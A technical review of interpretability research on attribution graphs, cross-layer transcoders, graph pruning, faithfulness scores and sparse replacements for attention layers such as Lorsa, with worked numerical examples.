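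Small differences on such rankings mean little, because the order depends on the measure. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared a method designed to capture interactions between components with a rival, Matryoshka Attribution. Each led on some measures, and their totals on one were 41.1 and 41.2. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) raises a more basic problem with faithfulness. It produced 1,680 circuits, using four discovery methods on 14 tasks. Among circuits of the same size from the same method, a more faithful one sometimes behaved worse on new examples.

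## Attribution graphs and the faithfulness of replacement models

A trace can be exact for a set of transcoders and still be wrong about the model they approximate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) kept the exact linear attributions of the 2024 graphs but tested the results by intervening on the original models, an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They called their diagrams attribution graphs.

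### What carried over from 2024

Like Ge and colleagues, the Anthropic team replaced the MLPs with sparse features, recorded the attention patterns and normalisation scale in one run, and held them fixed. Each edge is then a linear effect for that prompt, and the edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation. The encoders have no bias terms, so the sum does not need the extra leaves that the 2024 theorem omitted.

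Attention outputs have no dictionary, so each edge sums all the linear routes between two features, including those through attention heads. The graph therefore doesn't show which head carried a contribution. Computing all the edges takes one backward pass per active feature, while hierarchical attribution needs only one pass in total because it scores nodes against a single target.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their work as "most similar" to that of Dunefsky and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues. They note that both groups used transcoders to compute graphs for single prompts and also studied weights that hold for every input. They credit Dunefsky and colleagues with essentially the same logic for building the graph. They list four differences in their own work: features that write to several layers, a more global pruning algorithm, error nodes and better visualisation tools. The difference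 in error nodes is smaller than it sounds, because Ge and colleagues' graphs also began with error nodes and lost them just before pruning.

*Circuit Tracing* mentions researchers who trained SAEs on attention outputs and multiplied features through the query and key matrices. That description fits both OpenMOSS papers, though the prose doesn't name He and colleagues. Anthropic had explicitly credited the Othello paper a year earlier, when it recommended the paper in its March 2024 updates and described how the paper traced features through MLP weights "with a fixed gating mask".

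Replacing every MLP at once changes what a model predicts. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, a 10-million-feature dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To make the output match exactly on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and token. These differences are the error nodes, which feed into later features but have no incoming edges.

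Adding the errors back would produce the exact match even with a dictionary of random features, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. In one example, a user asks for malware in scrambled, oddly capitalised text, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show where the refusal came from.

### Features that write to several layers

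Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'} .$$

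All the features train together to reconstruct all the MLP outputs. The direct weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ through the residual stream is the dot product of $t$'s encoder direction with the sum of everything $s$ has written by then:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t}\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot \mathbf{e}_t .$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graph. In many models the residual stream grows through the layers, so later layers have to amplify old information to keep it readable. Per-layer transcoders represent each amplification with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph had Copenhagen features only in layer 1.

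The same prompt shows the risk. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and they then reinforced each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph does not show this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this graph is unfaithful to the original model if the model works that way.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Suppose a layer 1 feature always activates a layer 2 feature, both have an activation of 1, and each writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that depends on the length of a feature's combined decoder, so the pair's total penalty is $2\tanh(c)$ for some positive constant $c$. A single layer 1 feature that writes both vectors has a combined decoder of length $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is only $\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,c)$. This single feature gives the same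 outputs but removes the intermediate step that a circuit is supposed to reveal.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The cross-layer transcoders matched the model's behaviour but represented multi-step circuits as sums of single steps. The 2024 transcoders can't fail this way because their features write to only one layer. However, a 2025 toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, built around the absolute-value function, showed that a transcoder can still compute the right output through a different mechanism from the layer it imitates.

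### Pruning by total influence

An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total coming into the same node. If $A_{v,u}$ is the edge from $u$ to $v$, then

$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'}|A_{v,u'}|}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I .$$

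The powers of $\hat A$ count paths of one step, two steps and so on, so $B_{t,u}$ is the total influence of node $u$ on the output $t$ over all paths. By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total, then prunes the edges between them with a 98% threshold. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

To compare this with hierarchical attribution, which stops the gradient at weak nodes during the backward pass, take a graph with three leaves. Leaf $e_1$ supplies all of feature $m_1$, $e_2$ supplies $m_2$ and $m_3$, and $e_3$ supplies $n$. The output is

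$$t = m_1 + m_2 + m_3 - n = 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 1.5 = 2.$$

The absolute values of the four edges into $t$ sum to 5, so $m_1$ has an influence of $2.5/5 = 0.5$. The table uses a threshold of 0.6 for hierarchical attribution and the default of 80% for influence.

| Node | Hierarchical score | Kept? | Influence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 2.5 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| $m_2$ | 0.5 | no | 0.1 | no |
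| $m_3$ | 0.5 | no | 0.1 | no |
| $n$ | −1.5 | no | 0.3 | yes |
| $e_1$ | 2.5 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| $e_2$ | 0 | no | 0.2 | no |
| $e_3$ | 0 | no | 0.3 | yes |

Pruning by influence keeps the suppressor $n$ and its source, because it ranks edges by size. Hierarchical attribution drops both, so the only remaining leaf appears to explain 125% of the output.

Hierarchical attribution handles $e_2$ better because it stops the gradient. Without that step, raising the influence threshold to 90% adds $e_2$ to the graph but leaves out $m_2$ and $m_3$, so $e_2$ has no route to the output.

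The two methods also treat cancellation differently. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, made up of $+10$ from $a$ and $-9$ from $b$, and contributes 1 to a logit of 10 whose other inputs are all positive. Before any pruning, the gradient method scores $a$ at 10, as much as the whole logit, and $b$ at $-9$. Influence assigns the feature 0.1 and divides that between $a$ and $b$, giving each about 0.05. This keeps a minor feature's inputs from dominating the graph. But removing $b$ would raise the feature from 1 to 10 and the logit from 10 to 19, and $b$'s score of about 0.05 doesn't reflect an effect that large.

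Neither method finds features whose inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when the model recognises a name. To find them, they paired prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin, and examined features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The same comparison would work for the 2024 graphs.

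### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores also use influence to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens along paths made only of features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence. Losses to error nodes compound along a path, so the earlier four-step chain that lost 20% at each step has a completeness score of 0.8 but a replacement score of about 0.41.

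On a prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones. The replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37. Path length probably explains most of that gap. On a capital-city analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph, and $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 while $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40. A higher replacement score can therefore reflect shorter paths, including paths that are too short because the transcoder skipped steps the model takes.

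The per-layer figures are the relevant ones for the GPT-2 graphs. Ge and colleagues' graphs probably lose more than these figures suggest, because they also pass through attention dictionaries, which have their own errors. Testing this requires no new training, since their method already records the edges and errors needed to compute the scores.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both scores to compare ways of enforcing sparsity in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Its method ranks a token's features across all layers together and keeps the top 360. "Per-Layer TopK" keeps the top 10 in each layer, and is also a cross-layer transcoder because its features write to later layers. Each dictionary had 32,768 features per layer, and the scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

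| Sparsity method | Active features per token | Variance missed | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The flexible budget helps because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. With 10 features per layer, the reconstruction missed about 5% to 12% of the variance in the first few layers but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 features and the last layer fewer than one on average.

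JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but came second on both scores, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. The scores therefore don't simply measure how well a dictionary imitates the MLPs. They also can't be used to detect a feature that produces the right output for the wrong reason, and the study includes no interventions on Qwen that could reveal one. Its results help in choosing among cross-layer designs but provide little evidence about the 2024 transcoders, apart from a warning that an equal budget for every layer is wasteful.

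### Interventions on the original model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations of chosen features, computed the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, and held the original model's MLP outputs at those values. The later layers then ran normally, except that the attention patterns stayed unchanged. They usually changed a group of similar features at once, often reversing the sign of their activations.

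The clearest case is Haiku's answer to "36+59=". The graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 and 6 in the same way.

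These intervention tests are less strict than they appear. When one feature feeds directly into another, the intervention is nearly certain to confirm the edge, because the graph and the test use the same fixed linear weights. Only predictions about effects further downstream have a real chance of failing. The team also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the output.

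A broader test avoided this selection by ablating every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measuring how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did. The comparison did not include the multi-step gradient scores that hierarchical attribution uses, so it doesn't settle which kind of score is better for pruning.

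In the most direct test of faithfulness, the team perturbed a feature in both the 18-layer model and its error-corrected replacement, then compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the squared size of the change. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did not help and seemed slightly worse.

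This result is relevant to the GPT-2 graphs because the team repeated the test with per-layer transcoders. The direction of the changes matched about as well as with the cross-layer design, but in the largest dictionaries the errors grew slightly faster over several layers. If GPT-2 Small behaves similarly, a single edge in Ge and colleagues' graphs is fairly trustworthy, but a chain through most of the model's 12 layers could be quite inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the normalisation scale constant causes much of the error in the size of the changes, and the 2024 method also holds it constant.

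### Transcoder features that are really neurons

Ge and colleagues justified replacing the MLP on the grounds that transcoder features are interpretable and neurons generally are not. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

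These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the input along two directions and multiplies the results. When a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to the sum or the difference of those directions, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two possible features.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for most activations in late layers. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they rose from 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary and from 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders, which had about 38%. They were much rarer in early layers.

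The researchers then tested whether neurons could replace the transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only each layer's most active neurons and set the others to zero. This worked badly on its own, but after they trained one linear map to correct each layer's pruned output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders. They compared predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The same pattern appeared in other models.

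The neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, though, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence itself, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity.

Evidence about mechanism supports the same conclusion. The Jacobian of a layer describes how each output responds to a small change in each input, so two layers can agree on their outputs and still have different Jacobians. The transcoders' Jacobians matched those of the real MLPs mainly through the neuron features. Most neuron features also reappeared when the researchers retrained a dictionary from a different random start. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features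 (94%) had a close match in the second run, compared with roughly 9% of the other features. If a feature's existence depends on the random start, it is doubtful that an edge into it describes the model itself.

Transcoders do have advantages over neurons. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while neurons almost never did. Neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but less interpretable across the full range of activations. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active features per token, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, but another did not.

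These results are for per-layer transcoders, the kind Ge and colleagues used, so they are more relevant to Ge and colleagues' graphs than results about cross-layer designs are. However, none of the 13 transcoders was for GPT-2, whose MLPs are not gated, and the share of neuron features varied a good deal between models. It would be easy to check GPT-2 Small by comparing each feature's encoder and decoder with the weights of the 3,072 neurons in its layer. If the late-layer features were mostly neurons, the February 2024 approach of tracing through neurons would look better than it did at the time.

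### A replication on a known mechanism

Several groups have rebuilt Anthropic's method, and a review on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features, reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most relevant here because it uses GPT-2 Small. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%.

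Goodfire used the year-completion task that Dunefsky and colleagues had studied, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found the MLP neurons that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest direct edges to the top 10 predictions. It then measured each feature's effect on every possible end year for every start year.

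Many of the features were plainly relevant. One of the most influential, in layer 8, is active just before large years in text full of dates, and it raises the logits of years after 12. But it does so almost regardless of the start year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Goodfire considered this puzzling, but the method makes it unavoidable. A feature's measured effect on end year $z$ after start year $y$ is

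$$a_f(y)\,\big(\mathbf{d}_f\cdot\mathbf{u}_z\big),$$

where $a_f(y)$ is its activation, $\mathbf{d}_f$ is the sum of its decoder directions and $\mathbf{u}_z$ is the unembedding vector for $z$. Only the activation depends on the start year, so a feature can promote its favoured years more or less strongly but can't change which years they are. To compute "greater than", the model has to combine features that are active for different start years.

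Some of the features fit this description. One is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes end years from 10 to about 30. Others fit less well. One, ranked 14th of 137, promotes years below about 27 and suppresses later ones, and another promotes even numbers after odd start years. Goodfire judged the overall results less clean than those Hanna and colleagues had found with neurons, and suggested that choosing features from a single prompt may have included irrelevant ones.

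Goodfire did not add up the features' effects for each start year, which would show whether together they produce the right cutoff, and it did not ablate the features in GPT-2. The replication therefore shows that the method finds relevant features with little manual work, but not that it recovers the known mechanism. The odd features could also come from the dictionary's cross-layer design rather than from GPT-2. Running the same analysis with Ge and colleagues' per-layer transcoders would distinguish between these explanations.

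## Replacing attention as well as the MLP

In the 2024 graphs, transcoders replaced the MLPs but not the attention layers. Researchers copied each head's attention pattern from the recorded run and explained it afterwards, one score at a time, or not at all. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* defends fixing the patterns on the grounds that the OV circuit alone is "extremely informative", because it determines what a head takes from each token. But the OV circuit can't show why the head attended to that token and not another, which is often the main question. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to choose which option to attend to.

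In April 2025 the OpenMOSS team proposed replacing the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which is to an attention layer roughly what a transcoder is to an MLP.

### Why heads are a poor unit for tracing

Lorsa is motivated by attention superposition, which the team first reported in Othello-GPT. Superposition can make heads as hard to interpret as polysemantic neurons. He, Wang and colleagues cite successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms and copying, and a survey of GPT-2 in which more than 90% of the heads could not be interpreted.

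A feature is harder to trace when its activation comes through several attention heads. If it gets 60% through one head and 40% through another, explaining it means explaining two attention scores, and parts of each score may have nothing to do with the feature.

The best quantitative evidence for attention superposition comes from Anthropic's *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It describes multitoken transcoders, whose features move information between tokens using a learned blend of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. The restricted features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens.

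### How Lorsa works

A Lorsa layer has far more heads than the layer it replaces, but each head reads and writes along only one direction. For head $h$, with attention pattern $A^h$, reading direction $\mathbf{w}_v^h$ and writing direction $\mathbf{w}_o^h$, the layer computes

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(\mathbf{w}_v^h\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\mathrm{Top}K(i)} z_i^h\,\mathbf{w}_o^h .$$

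The number $z_i^h$ is the head's activation at token $i$. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute to the output, so training needs no sparsity penalty and minimises the squared error between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ and the original layer's output.

For example, a head might give 0.75 of its attention to a token where it reads 4 and 0.25 to a token where it reads 0.4. Its activation is $3 + 0.1 = 3.1$, almost all of it from the first token. An earlier feature $k$, active at token $j$ with strength $f_{k,j}$, contributes

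$$A^h_{ij}\, f_{k,j}\,\big(\mathbf{w}_v^h\cdot\mathbf{d}_k\big).$$

The corresponding formula for an attention SAE feature sums over all the original heads. Here there is only one head with one attention pattern, so a researcher has to explain only a single score to understand why the node read from token $j$.

He, Wang and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two open models, Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B, using 800 million tokens for each.

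| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Independent QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

There are far fewer QK circuits than heads because each group of 64 heads (128 in Llama) shares one. Ideally each head would also have its own one-dimensional QK circuit, but performance fell sharply when the researchers made the QK dimension smaller than in the original heads. They therefore kept it at full size and shared the circuits to save parameters. They acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on its outputs.

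A Pythia layer has thousands of Lorsa heads but only 96 attention patterns. Heads in a group often have related functions, so sharing a pattern does little harm. But the researchers also found groups with no clear connection between the heads. In those groups, one pattern must serve several purposes, which is the problem Lorsa was meant to solve.

Another test measured how much Lorsa gains from learning new attention patterns. Lorsa failed to explain 11.3% of the variance in the attention output when its QK circuits were randomly initialised, and 12.4% when they were copied from the original model and frozen. He, Wang and colleagues infer that Lorsa learns information missing from the original circuits. They may be right, but the original patterns did nearly as well, and a lower error doesn't show that the new patterns are closer to how the model works. The objective compares only outputs,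 so a Lorsa head could produce the right output while attending to different tokens from the original model.

### What the heads do

Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known attention heads. In Pythia-160M, these include induction heads, name movers, successor heads, heads that suppress copying, and attention sinks, which attend to the first token. One induction head works only for the word "you". It attends mainly when a feature for the current token, such as "thank", matches a feature at an earlier "you" that marks the previous token as "thank". Its output comes about equally from two of the model's original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction.

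Llama 3.1 8B has a family of arithmetic heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about each number to the final token:

| Number | First head | Second head | Third head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | between 27 and 43 | last digit 4, 5 or 6 | last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | between 55 and 99 | between 38 and 63 | last digit 2 |

In each row, only one number satisfies all three conditions, so the heads supply enough information to identify both numbers. This doesn't show that later layers combine the conditions this way.

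In other Llama heads, every later token in a sentence attends to words on one topic, such as the presidency. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a report of induction heads that match characters within tokens instead of whole tokens.

### How interpretable and complete it is

To measure interpretability, the team had GPT-4o describe each head or feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, then predict its behaviour on other examples from the description alone. They scored 100 Lorsa heads and 100 attention SAE features per layer. Lorsa did significantly better in 6 of 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15, so the two methods are about equally interpretable. The paper also claims that Lorsa is better for discovering circuits,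 but the April 2025 version supports this mainly with the argument about having one pattern per node, and does not compare scores for Lorsa and SAE circuits.

The researchers also estimated how many original heads each Lorsa head draws on, by counting the fewest that together supply over 90% of its output. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the remaining quarter from three or more. (The main text gives the share spread across multiple heads as about 25%, which fits only the last group.) This supports attention superposition, though some of the spread may be redundancy. For instance, the "you" head combines two heads that do much the same thing.

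Lorsa generally reconstructs attention outputs less accurately than SAEs do, whereas transcoders did better than SAEs in most layers of GPT-2 Small. Lorsa and SAEs tend to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so some of what they miss may be hard for any sparse dictionary to represent.

Most of the Lorsa heads and most features in the attention SAEs were inactive. According to the page for OpenMOSS's software library, *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), in August 2025 the team attributed dead features in attention dictionaries to the low-rank structure of attention outputs and proposed a new way to initialise the dictionaries.

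### A fully sparse two-layer model

In an appendix, He, Wang and colleagues replaced the attention layers of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and the MLPs with transcoders. They traced contributions through the Lorsa heads, then explained the attention by multiplying features through the QK circuit, as Ge and colleagues had done in GPT-2 Small. They obtained a clear graph of induction and also tested the QK explanation by ablation.

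However, induction needs only attention, and the team found no interesting graphs that involved transcoder features, which they attributed to the small model's limited abilities. The experiment therefore shows that the attention half of the method can recover a known circuit, but it does not show that the two kinds of replacement work well together. In the larger models, early attempts to find Lorsa heads that compose through their queries or keys failed.

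### Complete replacement models

In April 2026 OpenMOSS released Llama Scope 2, a set of Lorsa layers and transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The team calls the combination a complete replacement model because it replaces attention as well as the MLPs. Anyone can generate graphs from it on Neuronpedia (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The configuration listed there has about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with $K = 64$.

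A graph contains two kinds of node, transcoder features and Lorsa heads. When a user selects a Lorsa head, the site also lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention, along with the top "marginal" contributors. If "marginal" has its usual meaning, a query feature's marginal contribution is its total over all key features, and a key feature's is its total over all query features.

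The two lists can rank features differently. Suppose query feature A adds 3 to a score when paired with one key feature and subtracts 2 when paired with another, while query feature B adds 1 with each. The largest pair involves A, but the marginal totals are 1 for A and 2 for B. The query totals and the key totals each sum to the full score of 3, so adding them together would count the score twice.

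The graphs extend Anthropic's circuit tracing, as Lin and colleagues say, but several of the main ideas come from the OpenMOSS team's earlier work. The team's 2024 graphs already combined transcoders with a sparse node for each attention function, and used pairs of features to explain attention scores. Lorsa mainly improves on this by giving each attention node a single pattern to explain. The explanation still covers only the score before the softmax, so it leaves out the competition between tokens.

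Neither Lin and colleagues' announcement nor the release page, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, gives a figure for how faithfully the replacement model imitates Qwen3-1.7B or mentions error nodes or pruning. OpenMOSS may have published these details elsewhere, but without them it is hard to know how far to trust a graph. Accumulated reconstruction errors had already led Kamath and colleagues to abandon similar layouts in Anthropic's models.

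### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Anthropic had also tried to train a wide replacement for an attention layer. Like Lorsa, it had many heads and learned to reproduce the original layer's output. But where Lorsa fixes the OV circuit at one dimension, Jermyn and colleagues let each head's dimensions vary and used a penalty to keep them small. In the form they favoured, each head costs

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1,$$

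where $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Roughly, it measures how many directions a matrix uses and how strongly.

The limits on $\beta$ make the penalty separate unrelated functions while keeping related ones together. For example, four unrelated rules of the form "if this token came earlier and that one is here now, predict a third" each need one direction of strength 1 in both circuits. The penalty for a single head that implements all four is $(4\times4)^{\beta}$, or 8 if $\beta = 0.75$. Four separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, for a total of 4, which is lower than the single head's penalty whenever $\beta$ is above $\tfrac12$.

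An induction head that matches tokens along four directions and copies information along another four also has a cost of 8. But any of the four matches can trigger any of the four copies, so replacing it would take 16 one-dimensional heads, one for each combination, with a total cost of 16. Keeping one head therefore has a lower cost, as it does whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

The replacement layer learned some recognisable heads, including apparent induction heads, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to scale to many heads, had many design choices to tune, and had no clear metric for comparing versions. They concluded that the approach could probably work but would not be easy, and turned to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem. Lorsa's later progress supports that judgment. Its fixed OV dimension and fixed number of active heads leave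 fewer choices to tune.

Lorsa's heads are simple because each has only one output dimension, but many attention functions may need more. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped multitoken transcoder features by the heads they used, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign that attention functions typically have one output dimension or any other particular number. If so, a Lorsa head is often only part of a larger function, which may be why Lorsa finds separate induction heads for "you", for "ve" and for last names.

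The group's multitoken transcoders could not explain attention patterns because they took them from the original heads. The group then tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. With one direction per feature, it struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately using few active features, and the reconstruction relied almost entirely on about 1,000 induction features. The Lorsa team had the same difficulty when it reduced Lorsa's QK dimension, so attention patterns may need several dimensions.

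### Tracing scores through feature pairs

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues went back to the original attention heads and split their scores into contributions from pairs of features, as OpenMOSS had done in 2024, with extra terms for the bias and the dictionary's error. They say the most closely related earlier work did this for important heads in the IOI task using transcoder-based graphs, a description that fits Ge and colleagues' paper.

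Kamath and colleagues also systematically identified which heads to explain. For each edge in a graph, they calculated a "head loading", which measures how much each head contributed to that edge. This is impractical when features are several layers apart, because information can take many routes through the heads in between. With 12 heads per layer and the option to skip each layer, five layers allow $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes. They therefore placed SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. Ge and colleagues' graphs already had dictionaries at every attention layer, but the researcher had to choose which heads' scores to decompose.

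In the clearest demonstration, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traces the answer to rather generic features on "banana", which don't explain the difference. The head loadings explain it by showing that a different set of heads carried the information in each case. Pairs of banana and yellow features raise the scores of one set, the "concordance heads", and lower those of the other, the "discordance heads". Pairs of banana and red features have the opposite effect. This comparison takes place entirely in the QK circuits, so a graph with fixed attention patterns would not show it.

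The team confirmed the explanation by strengthening a red feature and weakening a yellow one in the query input of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also appeared to distinguish correct sums, such as $18+5=23$, from incorrect ones, such as $18+6=23$.

Another experiment shows why such tests must still account for self-repair. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", partly because some heads attend to the names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the features for such names from the key input of selected heads, the model began predicting generic aunt names instead. The team had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when it froze the attention patterns of the other heads. This suggests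 that later heads had been compensating.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" may explain why one-dimensional QK circuits don't work well. Two kinds of pair contributed to the score: "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and one aunt-name feature with another. The mixed pairs contributed little. In a one-dimensional circuit, the score is a single query number times a single key number. If these are $a+b$ and $c+d$, the product includes $ad$ and $bc$ as well as the intended $ac$ and $bd$. Keeping the two matches separate takes at least two dimensions.

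For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and that moving those features to another option could change the model's answer. But they could not trace most of how the model had worked out which option was correct, because error nodes obscured it.

### Making the model's own attention sparse

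Another approach is to simplify the attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training GPT-2 to make most of its attention connections inactive. It then compares attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders trained on the original and sparse models. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution along an average edge. In one example, five heads were enough, compared with more than 40 in the original.

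These graphs are easier to read and need no separate dictionary for attention. But they describe the retrained model, which may have learned to do the same task with different heads, so they can't replace a trace of the original GPT-2.
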